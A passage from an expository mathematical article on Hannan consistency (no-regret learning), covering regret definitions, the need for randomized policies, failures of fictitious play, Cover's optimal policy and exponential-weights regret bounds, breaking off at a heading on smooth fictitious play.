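# Hannan consistency and universally consistent policies

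## What does it mean for a policy to be Hannan-consistent?

Hannan consistency is a performance guarantee for an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly without knowing what produces the results. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, possibly at random, based on everything seen so far. It is Hannan-consistent if its long-run average payoff is at least what the agent would have averaged by always repeating the single action that looks best in hindsight. The guarantee must hold whatever generates the outcomes, including the weather, a market, or an opponent who has studied the policy and wants it to fail. The statisticians David Blackwell and James Hannan found the first such policies in the 1950s. Economists also call the property universal consistency, and computer scientists usually call it no-regret learning.

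The standard of comparison is low, since repeating one action forever is rarely a good strategy. This low standard lets the guarantee hold with almost no assumptions about the environment.

### The decision problem

The model here follows *Conditional Universal Consistency* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1995). In each round t = 1, 2, 3, ..., the agent chooses an action a from a finite set of N actions and then observes an outcome y from a finite set of outcomes. It receives a payoff u(a, y) between 0 and 1. The agent knows u, so after seeing the outcome it can work out what every other action would have earned in that round.

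The history is the list of all actions and outcomes to date. A policy maps each history to a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws its next action from that distribution. Game theorists call this a strategy in a repeated game. An outcome function, which the agent does not know, maps each history to a probability distribution over outcomes.

Given the history, the agent and nature make their draws independently, so an opponent may remember every past round and even know the policy's formula, but cannot see the random draw that determines the current action. This restriction matters because an opponent who can predict the action exactly can always choose the outcome that makes it fail. Every universally consistent policy must therefore randomize at least some of the time.

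Outcome functions can be simple or adversarial. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), a textbook, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call an opponent oblivious if the whole sequence of outcomes is fixed before play begins. They think this is realistic for forecasting the weather or predicting the bits of a speech signal, where the forecast doesn't affect later outcomes. A nonoblivious, or reactive, opponent chooses each outcome based on the agent's earlier actions. They give the stock market as an obvious example.

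### Regret and the definition

External regret measures how much a policy has lost by comparison with the best constant action. After T rounds it is

R_T = max over a of [ u(a, y_1) + … + u(a, y_T) ] − [ u(a_1, y_1) + … + u(a_T, y_T) ]

where a_t is the action the agent took in round t and y_t the outcome that occurred. The first bracket holds the outcomes fixed and replaces all the agent's actions by one action a. Average regret is R_T divided by T.

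Matching pennies is a simple example. The agent announces heads or tails, the outcome is heads or tails, and the payoff is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose heads comes up in 60 of the first 100 rounds and the policy wins 50 of them. Announcing heads every time would have won 60 rounds, and announcing tails every time would have won 40. The regret is 60 − 50 = 10, and the average regret is 0.10. An agent told each outcome in advance would have won all 100 rounds, but no policy can guarantee anything close to that against an arbitrary opponent, so the definition compares the policy only with the best fixed action.

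A policy is Hannan-consistent if, for every outcome function,

lim sup R_T / T ≤ 0 with probability one, as T grows without bound.

The condition on the upper limit (lim sup) means that for any positive margin, however small, there is a round after which average regret never exceeds it. "With probability one" refers to the policy's own random draws and to any chance in the outcomes. The agent fixes one policy first, and that same policy must satisfy the condition against every outcome function.

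Regret can be negative, since a policy that changes its action at the right moments can beat every constant action. If outcomes alternate between heads and tails for 100 rounds, the best constant action wins 50, so a policy that wins every round has regret 50 − 100 = −50. The definition therefore requires "at most zero", because a policy that does better than the benchmark has not failed. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, who work with losses instead of payoffs, write the condition with an equals sign.

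Many practical algorithms meet a slightly weaker condition. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), a study of algorithms that search game trees by random sampling, defines a policy as ε-Hannan consistent if the upper limit of its average regret is at most ε with probability one. Exact Hannan consistency is the case ε = 0. Suppose the proportions in the matching pennies example continued forever, with heads at 60 per cent and the policy winning half the time. Average regret would stay at 0.10, so the policy could be ε-Hannan consistent only for ε of 0.10 or more.

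A hundred rounds can't show whether a policy is Hannan-consistent, because the definition concerns only the limit. Luck also plays a large part in short runs. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's actual payoff falls short of the payoff expected from its randomized choices by at most the square root of (T/2) ln(1/δ). With δ at one per cent, this bound is about 15 points over 100 rounds, more than the whole regret in the example. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 152 points, so a hundredfold increase in rounds reduces the bound per round only tenfold, from about 0.15 to 0.015.

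A finite version of the definition gives a guarantee by a fixed stage. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (2024) calls an agent (δ, ε, T)-consistent if its average regret after T stages is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever strategy its partner follows. This is stricter than the asymptotic definition in one important respect, because the same T must work against every partner. The limit definition alone would let the time a policy needs grow without bound as partners get harder.

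Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a lemma that makes it easier to check a policy against opponents who react to it. The lemma applies to policies whose probabilities in each round depend only on past outcomes, and not on the agent's own past draws. For such a policy, the regret computed from expected payoffs depends only on the outcome sequence. If that regret is small for every fixed sequence, it is small for whichever sequence a reactive opponent produces. The bound on the gap between actual and expected payoffs then extends the result to actual payoffs. A proof against oblivious opponents therefore also covers reactive ones for external regret, though it leaves open whether external regret is still the right measure when the opponent reacts.

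### The benchmark as a best reply

There is another way to write the benchmark, and most of what follows depends on it. Let f_T(y) be the fraction of the first T rounds in which outcome y occurred. The numbers f_T(y) form the empirical distribution of outcomes. The average payoff of a constant action a over those rounds is the sum over all outcomes y of f_T(y) u(a, y), because the order of the rounds makes no difference to a constant action. This is exactly the expected payoff of a against one random draw from f_T. Write V(f) for the highest expected payoff that any action can achieve against a distribution f. Then

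average regret = V(f_T) − average payoff of the policy.

The best constant action in hindsight is therefore a best reply to the empirical distribution. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, define a strategy as Hannan-consistent if it guarantees a long-run average payoff as large as the best-reply payoff against the empirical distribution of the other players' actions. In matching pennies, V(f) is the larger of the two frequencies, or 0.60 in the example.

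The rewriting also shows that the benchmark depends only on how often each outcome occurred. Sixty heads followed by forty tails gives the same benchmark as the same hundred outcomes in a random order, even though an agent that predicted the first pattern would win every round.

### Two consequences

Suppose first that nature draws each outcome independently from a fixed distribution p that the agent does not know. By the law of large numbers, the empirical distribution f_T converges to p with probability one. Since V is continuous, V(f_T) converges to V(p), so a Hannan-consistent policy must average at least V(p) in the long run. No policy can average more, because each outcome is drawn from p regardless of the history, and no action has an expected payoff above V(p). The policy therefore earns the same long-run average as if the agent had known p from the start. For example, if the agent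 is guessing the flips of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of its guesses will be correct in the long run.

Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, call a rule "consistent", rather than "universally consistent", if it does as well as a best response to the average of play when opponents draw independently from a fixed distribution. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) builds on this weaker requirement in a model of an agent learning how a principal behaves, and quotes their description of it as "the minimal learning property". Regret in that model compares the agent with the best expected payoff under the principal's true, unchanging strategy, so it is never negative, whereas hindsight regret uses realized outcomes and can be negative.

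Consistency is a much weaker property than universal consistency. Fictitious play, which chooses a best reply to the observed frequencies of past outcomes, is consistent against independent draws from a distribution p. As the frequencies settle near p, it eventually chooses only actions that are optimal against p. But it is not universally consistent, because an opponent who can compute those frequencies can also compute its next action.

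The other consequence is that a Hannan-consistent policy averages at least the minmax value of the one-round game in the long run, against any opponent. The minmax value is the smallest value V takes over all distributions f. It is the payoff to which an opponent could hold the agent if the opponent had to commit to a distribution of outcomes and the agent replied as well as possible. V(f_T) can never be lower than this minimum, and a Hannan-consistent policy averages at least V(f_T) in the long run. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the minmax value is also the most an agent could secure in a single round by choosing its own probabilities.

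In matching pennies, the frequencies of heads and tails add up to one, so the larger is at least 1/2 and the guarantee is 1/2. Fudenberg and Levine give the minimax payoff as 0, but with payoffs of 1 and 0 the agent can secure 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. Their value would be right if the payoffs were 1 and −1, or if the agent could not randomize.

An agent that cared only about the worst case could toss that coin in every round instead of learning. It would win half the time against any opponent, even one who shows heads in 60 rounds out of every 100. Against that opponent, its average regret would settle at 0.10, as in the worked example. Hannan consistency rules this out. The policy must be as safe as the coin and also do better when the opponent plays one action more often than the other. Fudenberg and Levine report both properties for their own rule, which makes the probability of each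 action an exponential function of how well that action would do against past frequencies. The rule is approximately optimal when outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and it guarantees nearly the minmax payoff whatever the opponents do.

### Three meanings of a stationary environment

People often summarize these results by saying that a Hannan-consistent policy is optimal in a stationary environment. Whether this is true depends on what "stationary" means. The word always implies that something about the environment stays the same over time, but people use it in at least three senses.

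If it means **independent draws from one fixed distribution**, the gloss is correct, and the argument above proves it.

It may instead mean **a stationary process**, one whose statistical law does not change over time but in which an outcome can depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose each outcome in matching pennies repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Heads and tails then each take up half the rounds in the long run, so the best constant action averages 1/2, and a policy that averages 1/2 has no regret. Yet predicting that the last outcome will repeat would win 90 per cent of the time. Fudenberg and Levine use the example of strict alternation between heads and tails, where universal consistency requires the agent to win only half the rounds although simple rules can win them all. (Strict alternation is a stationary process in the technical sense if a fair coin decides which side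 comes first.) Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi once use the word more loosely, for any sequence of zeros and ones whose running average converges. Strict alternation also meets this condition, so convergence of the frequencies is not enough to make a consistent policy optimal. Because a consistent policy can miss such patterns, Fudenberg and Levine proposed a stronger criterion, which judges the policy separately within categories of rounds.

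Or it may mean **fixed responses to the agent's actions**. The environment's rule never changes, but what it does next depends on what the agent has just done. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round whatever the other player does. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. An agent that always defects against it has no regret, because defection was the better reply in each round taken alone, yet Fudenberg and Levine point out that the agent would have received a much higher total payoff by always cooperating. They consider Hannan consistency most natural when an agent meets randomly chosen, anonymous partners and so has little chance to influence how later ones behave.

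The minmax guarantee survives in all three settings. Full optimality follows only in the first.

### How the property got its names

The concept of regret predates the learning problem. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) traces it to the work of Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage on statistical decisions, and credits Hannan and Blackwell with rediscovering it for games. Blackwell used approachability, his theory of games in which payoffs are vectors and a player tries to steer the average payoff towards a chosen set. The Pacific Journal of Mathematics received his paper on the theory, *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, in September 1954 and published it in March 1956. He derived the regret result in a three-page paper, "Controlled random walks", which Celebratio Mathematica lists in the proceedings of the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians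 in Amsterdam, also printed in 1956.

Hannan came to the problem from statistics. As an army weather forecaster in the Second World War, he sometimes made forecasts by searching old records for days that resembled the present one. He then wrote a thesis on how to pool information across many separate decision problems. His 1957 paper, "Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play", measured performance by what he called modified regret, which is the player's average loss minus the lowest loss attainable against the empirical distribution of the opponent's past play. This is the same best-reply benchmark, stated for losses. Jerry Gaddum, a colleague in geometry, worked on the problem with him at first but dropped out as Hannan kept generalizing it. Gaddum's name still appears in some later work. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) calls the existence of such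 a policy the "Hannan-Gaddum theorem" and states the guarantee for expected average regret.

Blackwell published first, but it is hard to settle who found the result first. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), Hannan recalled hearing that Blackwell had publicly given him priority, but he had heard this secondhand and could not remember from whom. He also said that he had not seen that approachability applied to his problem, and that Blackwell saw the connection only later. It seems fairest to treat the two proofs as parallel discoveries by people who were in touch with each other.

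Few people noticed Hannan's work for some decades, which Gilliland and Ramamoorthi attribute partly to his cryptic style and notation. In the early 1990s Meir Feder, Neri Merhav and Michael Gutman, working on the prediction of individual sequences, and Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, working on how to choose among forecasters, published what the two interviewers describe as unrecognized Hannan strategies. Vohra later learned that others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s, according to The New York Times' *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (2006). Each discoverer had used a different name, such as "On Pseudo Games", "Universal Coding" or "Universal Portfolios", so a literature search would hardly have helped. Researchers in many areas also discovered and rediscovered exponential weighting schemes, one of the main techniques, according to *Efficient Algorithms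 for Online Decision Problems* (2005), which revives Hannan's original method.

The vocabulary still varies by field. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, speak of doing nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight, and give "combining expert advice" and "minimizing external regret" as names for the same problem. *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (2016) calls external regret "unconditional regret". "Universal consistency" is Fudenberg and Levine's term from 1995, and *Belief Affirming*, a paper on fictitious play, notes that its title names the same property in a slightly less general setting. The term "Hannan consistency" appears in a March 1999 draft by Hart and Mas-Colell, earlier than their 2001 article, where Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suggest it may have first appeared.

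In statistics, "universally consistent" has a different meaning. A classification or regression method is universally consistent if, for every probability distribution of the data, its error approaches, as the sample grows, the lowest error that any function of the observed features could achieve. The data are usually assumed to be independent draws from a single distribution. A Hannan-consistent policy has to work even when outcomes follow no fixed distribution, but it only has to match the best constant action.

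## Why must a universally consistent policy randomize?

A Hannan-consistent policy has to succeed against every outcome function, including one built from the policy's own formula. No policy that picks a definite action after every history can do this in a game like matching pennies. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, attributes the short proof to the information theorist Thomas Cover.

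### The impossibility proof

In matching pennies, any deterministic policy gives probability one to a single action after each history. An outcome function can therefore compute this action from the history and choose the other side of the coin. The policy then never matches, so its total payoff after T rounds is 0. But one side of the coin came up in at least T/2 of the rounds, and an agent that always announced that side would have won at least T/2. Therefore R_T ≥ T/2, and average regret is at least 1/2 however long play continues.

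The opponent can do this without watching the agent. Since neither side randomizes, anyone who knows the policy can work out the whole sequence of outcomes before play begins. Each deterministic policy therefore fails against at least one fixed sequence, which an oblivious environment could produce.

Fudenberg and Levine also connect the result with the minimax theorem. In matching pennies, an agent that cannot randomize can secure only 0 against an opponent who anticipates its choices, which is less than the minmax value of 1/2 that Hannan consistency guarantees.

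Not every decision problem requires randomness. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, always defecting leaves no regret.

Estimating probabilities more accurately cannot make a deterministic policy universally consistent. Many decision rules estimate the probability of each outcome from past data and then take the action with the highest expected payoff. Lomnitz and Feder (2013) point out in *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences* that if the estimate is deterministic, so is the resulting policy, and the proof applies to it. The proof therefore covers policies that use Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of every possible outcome before computing frequencies. It also covers a Bayesian agent that updates its beliefs correctly, chooses a best reply and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

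Forecasters face a similar obstacle. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 25 per cent of the days for which the forecast was a 25 per cent chance of rain. No deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated in every environment, as Philip Dawid observed in 1982 (cited in Fudenberg and Levine, *Learning and Equilibrium*, 2009), but randomized rules can be.

### How fictitious play fails

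In matching pennies, fictitious play chooses whichever side has come up more often so far. Suppose it chooses heads when the counts are equal, and the outcomes alternate, starting with tails.

| Round | Heads so far | Tails so far | Announcement | Outcome | Policy's total payoff | Best constant action's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | heads (tie) | tails | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | tails | heads | 0 | 1 |
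| 3 | 1 | 1 | heads (tie) | tails | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | tails | heads | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | heads (tie) | tails | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | tails | heads | 0 | 3 |

The pattern continues forever. The observed frequencies approach one half each, which describes the sequence accurately, yet the policy never wins. Its choice depends entirely on which side is slightly ahead, and that side always loses the next round. Tossing a coin at exact ties only halves the average regret. The policy then wins half of the odd rounds and none of the even ones, so its average payoff and average regret are both 1/4.

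Fictitious play can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit it. Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 review describes an example by Fudenberg and David Kreps, in which two players each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Both use fictitious play and start with imaginary counts of 1 for action A and √2 for action B. Each expects the other to choose B, so both choose A. The counts are now 2 and √2, so both choose B, and they keep switching together forever. Both earn 0 in every round, although either player's best constant action in hindsight would have averaged 1/2.

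This example depends on the players starting with the same beliefs. In *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes*, Monderer, Samet and Sela (1997) analyse a similar game in which the players want to choose the same action. They note that fictitious play avoids the problem for almost all initial beliefs.

### Why infrequent switching is enough

In their 1995 paper, Fudenberg and Levine also proved that fictitious play is consistent along any history on which it switches actions infrequently, meaning that the share of rounds with a switch tends to zero. Monderer and his co-authors independently proved the same result by comparing fictitious play with an imaginary policy that acts one round ahead of it.

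Let B_t be the total payoff of the best constant action over the first t rounds, with B_0 = 0. Fictitious play's action in round t + 1, written a_{t+1}, is the action that achieves B_t. Over the first t − 1 rounds, that action earned at most B_{t−1}, since no action earned more. Therefore

B_t ≤ B_{t−1} + u(a_{t+1}, y_t).

Adding these inequalities over all rounds up to T, and subtracting what the policy earned, gives

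R_T ≤ sum over t from 1 to T of [ u(a_{t+1}, y_t) − u(a_t, y_t) ].

The term for round t is zero if the policy keeps the same action in round t + 1. Otherwise it is at most 1, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The regret of fictitious play is therefore at most its number of switches. If it switches 100 times in 10,000 rounds, its average regret is at most 0.01. In the table it switches after every round, so the bound is 1 per round, which is uninformative.

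Against independent flips of a biased coin, fictitious play eventually stops switching, because one side takes a lead that it never loses. An opponent can make it switch in a constant share of rounds only by repeatedly bringing the leading actions back to a near tie. In their review, Fudenberg and Levine suggest randomizing when the agent is nearly indifferent. The smooth, sampled and perturbed versions of fictitious play all add randomness that matters most in these cases.

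Fictitious play can be consistent without converging. In a well-known game devised by Lloyd Shapley, two players using fictitious play cycle through their actions without converging. But Monderer and colleagues observe that the time between switches grows exponentially, so the share of rounds with a switch tends to zero and both players are consistent. The reverse happens in the example with A and B, where the frequencies converge to an equilibrium of the game but both players earn nothing.

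Monderer and colleagues also show that fictitious play never has negative regret. Playing a_t in all of the first t−1 rounds would have earned B_{t−1}, so B_t is at least B_{t−1} + u(a_t, y_t). Summing over rounds shows that B_T is at least the policy's total payoff. They use this to prove that when both players in a zero-sum game use fictitious play, their average payoffs converge to the value of the game. In matching pennies, two fictitious players therefore each win half the time in the long run, so the losing streak in the table requires an opponent that doesn't use fictitious play.

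They prove a stronger result for a version of fictitious play in continuous time, with no condition on switching. There the agent changes its action at the moment of a tie, so the change doesn't lower its payoff. In ordinary fictitious play the agent has to wait for the next round, and by then the new leading action may already be the wrong choice. But the continuous model excludes paths with infinitely many switches in a finite time, which rules out an opponent that reverses itself the instant the agent moves.

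### What the opponent may know

Randomization protects the agent only if the outcome in round t does not depend on the random draw that determines a_t. The model assumes this but lets the outcome depend on the policy's formula and on the history, so the two sides in effect choose simultaneously.

Suppose the policy announces heads with probability p. An opponent who knows p but not the draw can reduce the agent's expected payoff to the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is 0 if p is 0 or 1, but at p = 1/2 the agent expects 1/2 whatever the opponent does. Randomizing therefore helps most when the counts are nearly equal, which is when fictitious play is easiest to exploit.

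Shalev-Shwartz allows the opponent to know the random bits of all previous rounds, provided that the current round's bits remain hidden. This condition is easy to overlook when the opponent also randomizes. *Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and Learning Nash Equilibria* (2016) notes that its proof for reactive opponents implicitly assumes the two players' random draws are independent.

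The impossibility proof also applies to randomized policies if the opponent sees the coin land before choosing the outcome. The opponent can then pick the opposite side every time, and average regret is again at least 1/2. The same is true if the agent uses a pseudo-random number generator and the opponent knows its internal state.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study a decision problem of this kind, which they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the sure option, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other one was worth 1/2 more.

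Suppose the agent takes the sure option in a share q of the rounds. It earns q/2 per round on average, while always taking the sure option is credited with 1/2 and always taking the other option with q. The agent's average regret is therefore the larger of 1/2 and q, minus q/2. This is smallest at q = 1/2, where the regret is 1/4 and the agent earns only 1/4 per round. An agent that always takes the sure option has a higher average regret, 1/2, but earns 1/2 per round, the most possible here. So when the environment can predict the agent's choice exactly, average regret cannot vanish, and reducing it may also reduce the agent's payoff.

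Oesterheld and colleagues think that artificial agents can almost always satisfy the timing assumption in practice. To predict a program's random choices, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of the machine, and any random input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. They are still uncomfortable with a theory of rational choice that depends on the assumption, because one can imagine agents with no private source of randomness. Their own criterion, which doesn't need the assumption, requires an agent to keep testing hypotheses about how to act and to follow those that yield the payoffs they predict. An agent that meets this criterion learns to average at least 1/2 in the adversarial offer.

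### Actions that can be averaged

A deterministic policy can succeed if the agent's possible actions form a convex set, which contains every weighted average of its members. The set {heads, tails} is not convex, because it contains nothing halfway between the two. But suppose the agent may state any number p from 0 to 1, and receives p if the outcome is heads and 1 − p if it is tails. Stating p then gives the agent exactly the expected payoff of announcing heads with probability p in ordinary matching pennies.

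A randomized policy whose probabilities depend only on past outcomes and whose expected regret per round vanishes can be made deterministic. In each round, the agent states its probability of heads, p, instead of drawing an action. The new policy's regret equals the expected regret of the old one. The opponent may even see p before choosing the outcome, since the opponent could already compute it from the policy's formula. If p is 1/2, the agent receives 1/2 whichever outcome the opponent chooses.

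The same idea works whenever the payoff is a concave function of the agent's action, because playing the mean of a distribution then gives at least the expected payoff of drawing an action from it at random. Shalev-Shwartz states the problem for losses, which must be convex, and lets the environment choose the loss function after seeing the agent's action.

Fictitious play still fails when the action set is convex. When one side is ahead, the best fixed number is 0 or 1, so fictitious play jumps between the two and still earns nothing against the alternating sequence. Shalev-Shwartz gives a similar example and attributes the failure to the instability of the choices. His bound on regret is the inequality from the switching proof, except that actions can now change by small amounts, and a small change adds little to the bound.

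Some payoff functions provide this stability automatically. Suppose the agent predicts a number between 0 and 1 and loses half the squared error. The best constant prediction so far is the average of past outcomes, which moves by at most about 1/t in round t. Shalev-Shwartz bounds this policy's regret by 4(ln T + 1), which is about 41 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.004 per round. When payoffs are linear, as in the game of stating p, the agent has to slow its movements. One deterministic method is to take a small step after each round in the direction that would have raised that round's payoff. With a suitable step size, regret grows only in proportion to the square root of T.

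### Cover's exact solution

For binary prediction, Cover found the policy with the smallest possible worst-case expected regret. The agent must know the number of rounds T in advance. In each round, it imagines that fair coin flips will decide all later rounds, and it announces heads with the probability that heads would outnumber tails in the T − 1 rounds other than the current one, counting a tie as half. The lecture slides *A Bit of Sequence Prediction* solve a betting game by the same method, averaging the benchmark over fair coin flips for the remaining rounds.

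Suppose T is 100 and heads leads by 6 to 4 after ten rounds. The policy announces heads with probability of about 58 per cent, because a lead of two means little with 90 rounds left. If heads leads by 46 to 44 after 90 rounds, the probability is about 75 per cent. Fictitious play would announce heads with certainty in both cases.

Cover's policy has the same expected regret on every sequence, about 4 points over 100 rounds. No policy can guarantee less. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, every policy wins 50 rounds on average, while the more frequent side comes up about 54 times on average, so every policy must have an expected regret of at least about 4 on some sequence. Over 10,000 rounds, this minimum is about 40 points, or 0.004 per round. Lomnitz and Feder noted in 2013 that nobody knew the optimal form of randomization for decision problems in general, but Hannan consistency does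 not require it.

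## How do exponential weights and random perturbations make regret vanish?

A much simpler policy than Cover's works for any number of actions and any payoffs between 0 and 1. It gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the payoff the action would have earned so far, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, and independently Vladimir Vovk, introduced this exponential weights algorithm to computer science, according to *A continuous-time approach to online optimization* (2014).

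### The exponential weights rule

Let U_t(a) be the total payoff that action a would have earned in the first t rounds. Let η (eta) be a positive number, the learning rate. In round t the policy chooses action a with probability

p_t(a) = exp(η U_{t−1}(a)) / W_{t−1},

where W_{t−1} is the sum of exp(η U_{t−1}(b)) over all actions b. Before the first round every total is zero, so each action has probability 1/N.

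In matching pennies, the probability that the policy announces heads depends only on heads' lead over tails. With η = 0.0235, this probability is 51 per cent when heads leads by 2 and 91 per cent when heads leads by 100. One more outcome changes it by at most about 0.6 percentage points, whereas in fictitious play one outcome can change it from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Proof of the bound

The proof compares two estimates of how much the total weight W grows. As before, B_T is the total payoff of the best constant action. G_T is the policy's total expected payoff, with each round's expectation taken over that round's random draw.

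The total weight starts at W_0 = N. After T rounds it is at least as large as the weight of the best action, exp(η B_T). Therefore

ln(W_T / W_0) ≥ η B_T − ln N.

For the other estimate, consider a single round. The outcome y_t multiplies the weight of action a by exp(η u(a, y_t)), so

W_t / W_{t−1} = sum over a of p_t(a) exp(η u(a, y_t)).

The right-hand side is the expected value of exp(ηX), where X is the payoff of an action drawn with the policy's own probabilities. Let g_t be the expected value of X, which is the policy's expected payoff in round t. A lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives

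ln E[exp(ηX)] ≤ η g_t + η²/8.

To see why, treat the left-hand side as a function of η. It is 0 at η = 0, where its slope is g_t. Its second derivative is always the variance of X under some reweighted probabilities, and a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. Adding the inequality over all T rounds gives

ln(W_T / W_0) ≤ η G_T + η² T/8.

Combining the two estimates and dividing by η gives

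B_T − G_T ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left-hand side is the expected regret. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the same bound for losses. The proof requires no assumption about how the outcomes are generated, so the inequality holds for every sequence, including one that a reactive opponent produces during play.

The learning rate has to balance the two terms. A small η makes the policy slow to favour the best action, which costs up to (ln N)/η. A large η makes it overreact to recent outcomes, which costs up to ηT/8. The terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound is smallest:

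expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about η = 0.0235, and the regret bound is about 59 points, or 0.006 per round. The bound would be 694 points with η = 0.001 and 1,251 with η = 1.

The number of actions matters much less than the number of rounds. With 1,000 actions instead of two, the bound over 10,000 rounds rises only from 59 to 186. But the policy needs enough rounds to tell the actions apart. Blum and Mansour describe an environment in which, each round, a random half of the actions that have always earned 1 so far earn 1, and all other actions earn 0. No policy can expect to earn 1 in more than half the rounds, but if T is less than log₂ N, some action earns 1 in every round. With a million actions, this environment therefore gives every policy an expected average regret of at least 1/2 over the first 19 rounds.

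The bound improves when one action is nearly perfect. Suppose the agent knows in advance that the best action will fall short of the maximum possible total by at most L points. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a suitable learning rate then reduces the bound to √(2L ln N) + ln N. If L is 100 in the example with two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 12 points instead of 59.

### Why the square root is unavoidable

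The fair coin flips used to prove that no policy can beat Cover's in matching pennies also determine how fast regret must grow. Let D_t be the absolute difference between the numbers of heads and tails after t flips. After T flips, the more common side has come up (T + D_T)/2 times. Every policy wins T/2 rounds on average, so its expected regret is half the expected value of D_T.

When one side is ahead, the next flip is equally likely to increase or reduce D_t by one, so its expected value stays the same. When the counts are tied, the next flip must increase D_t from 0 to 1. The expected value of D_T is therefore the expected number of ties before the last flip, counting the start as one. The probability of a tie after 2k flips is about 1/√(πk), and adding these probabilities gives about √(2T/π) ties. Half of this is

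expected regret ≈ √(T/(2π)).

Over 10,000 rounds, there are about 80 ties, which gives the 40 points of Cover's policy. So no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T against every environment, although players who all use suitable learning rules against one another can sometimes do better.

Coin flips are a natural choice for this proof because no policy can gain by learning from them. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) shows that there is always a worst-case opponent that gives all actions the same expected payoff after every history. All policies have the same expected regret against such an opponent.

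With two actions, exponential weights guarantees regret of at most 59 points, while Cover's policy achieves 40. The gap disappears when there are many actions and many more rounds. Suppose each action's payoff in each round is a separate fair coin flip. Each action's total then has a standard deviation of √T/2, and the largest of N such totals exceeds the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or √(T ln N / 2), which matches the upper bound. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use this construction to show that no policy can improve the constant in general.

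### Unknown horizons and actual payoffs

The best learning rate depends on T, but Hannan consistency requires one policy that works for every T. If η stays fixed, the bound on average regret approaches η/8, so the policy is only ε-consistent, with ε = η/8.

One solution is to divide time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, restarting in each block with the learning rate that suits its length. This "doubling trick" increases the bound by a factor of about 3.41, from 59 to 201 points in the example.

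A gradually decreasing learning rate avoids the restarts. Let the policy use η_t in round t, and define

Φ_t(η) = (1/η) ln(W_t / N),

where W_t is computed with learning rate η. For fixed totals, Φ_t can only fall when η falls. Lowering the learning rate between rounds therefore never increases Φ, and by Hoeffding's lemma round t increases it by at most g_t + η_t/8. After T rounds, Φ is still at least B_T − (ln N)/η_T. Hence

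B_T − G_T ≤ (ln N)/η_T + (η_1 + … + η_T)/8.

With η_t = 2√(ln N / t), the right-hand side is at most √(T ln N), or about 83 points in the example. This holds at every round, and the agent never needs to know T. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) credits the bound to Sébastien Bubeck and describes it as the best then known for an unknown horizon. (It states the bound as 2√(T ln N), because payoffs there range over an interval twice as long.)

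For two actions, *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) gives the policy with the smallest possible regret guarantee that holds at all times. Its regret after t rounds is at most γ√t/2, where γ is a constant of about 1.307 from the theory of Brownian motion. After 10,000 rounds the bound is about 65 points, compared with 40 for a policy that is given the number of rounds in advance.

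These bounds apply to expected payoffs, but Hannan consistency concerns the payoffs the agent actually receives. In each round, the difference between the expected and actual payoff has mean zero given everything that happened before, so the running total of these differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of winnings in a fair game. By the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, the actual total payoff falls short of the expected total by at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the bound on luck from the first section.

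Now let δ = 1/T². The probability that actual regret after T rounds exceeds

√(T ln N) + √(T ln T)

is then at most 1/T². These probabilities have a finite sum over all T. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, when the probabilities of a series of events have a finite sum, only finitely many of the events occur, with probability one. So from some round onwards, actual regret never exceeds the expression above. Divided by T, that expression tends to zero, which proves that exponential weights with a decreasing learning rate is Hannan-consistent.

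The argument also bounds average regret after a finite number of rounds. For two actions, the bound is about 0.039 after 10,000 rounds and 0.005 after a million. The probability that average regret exceeds the bound in at least one round from the 10,000th onwards is about 1 in 10,000.

### Smooth fictitious play

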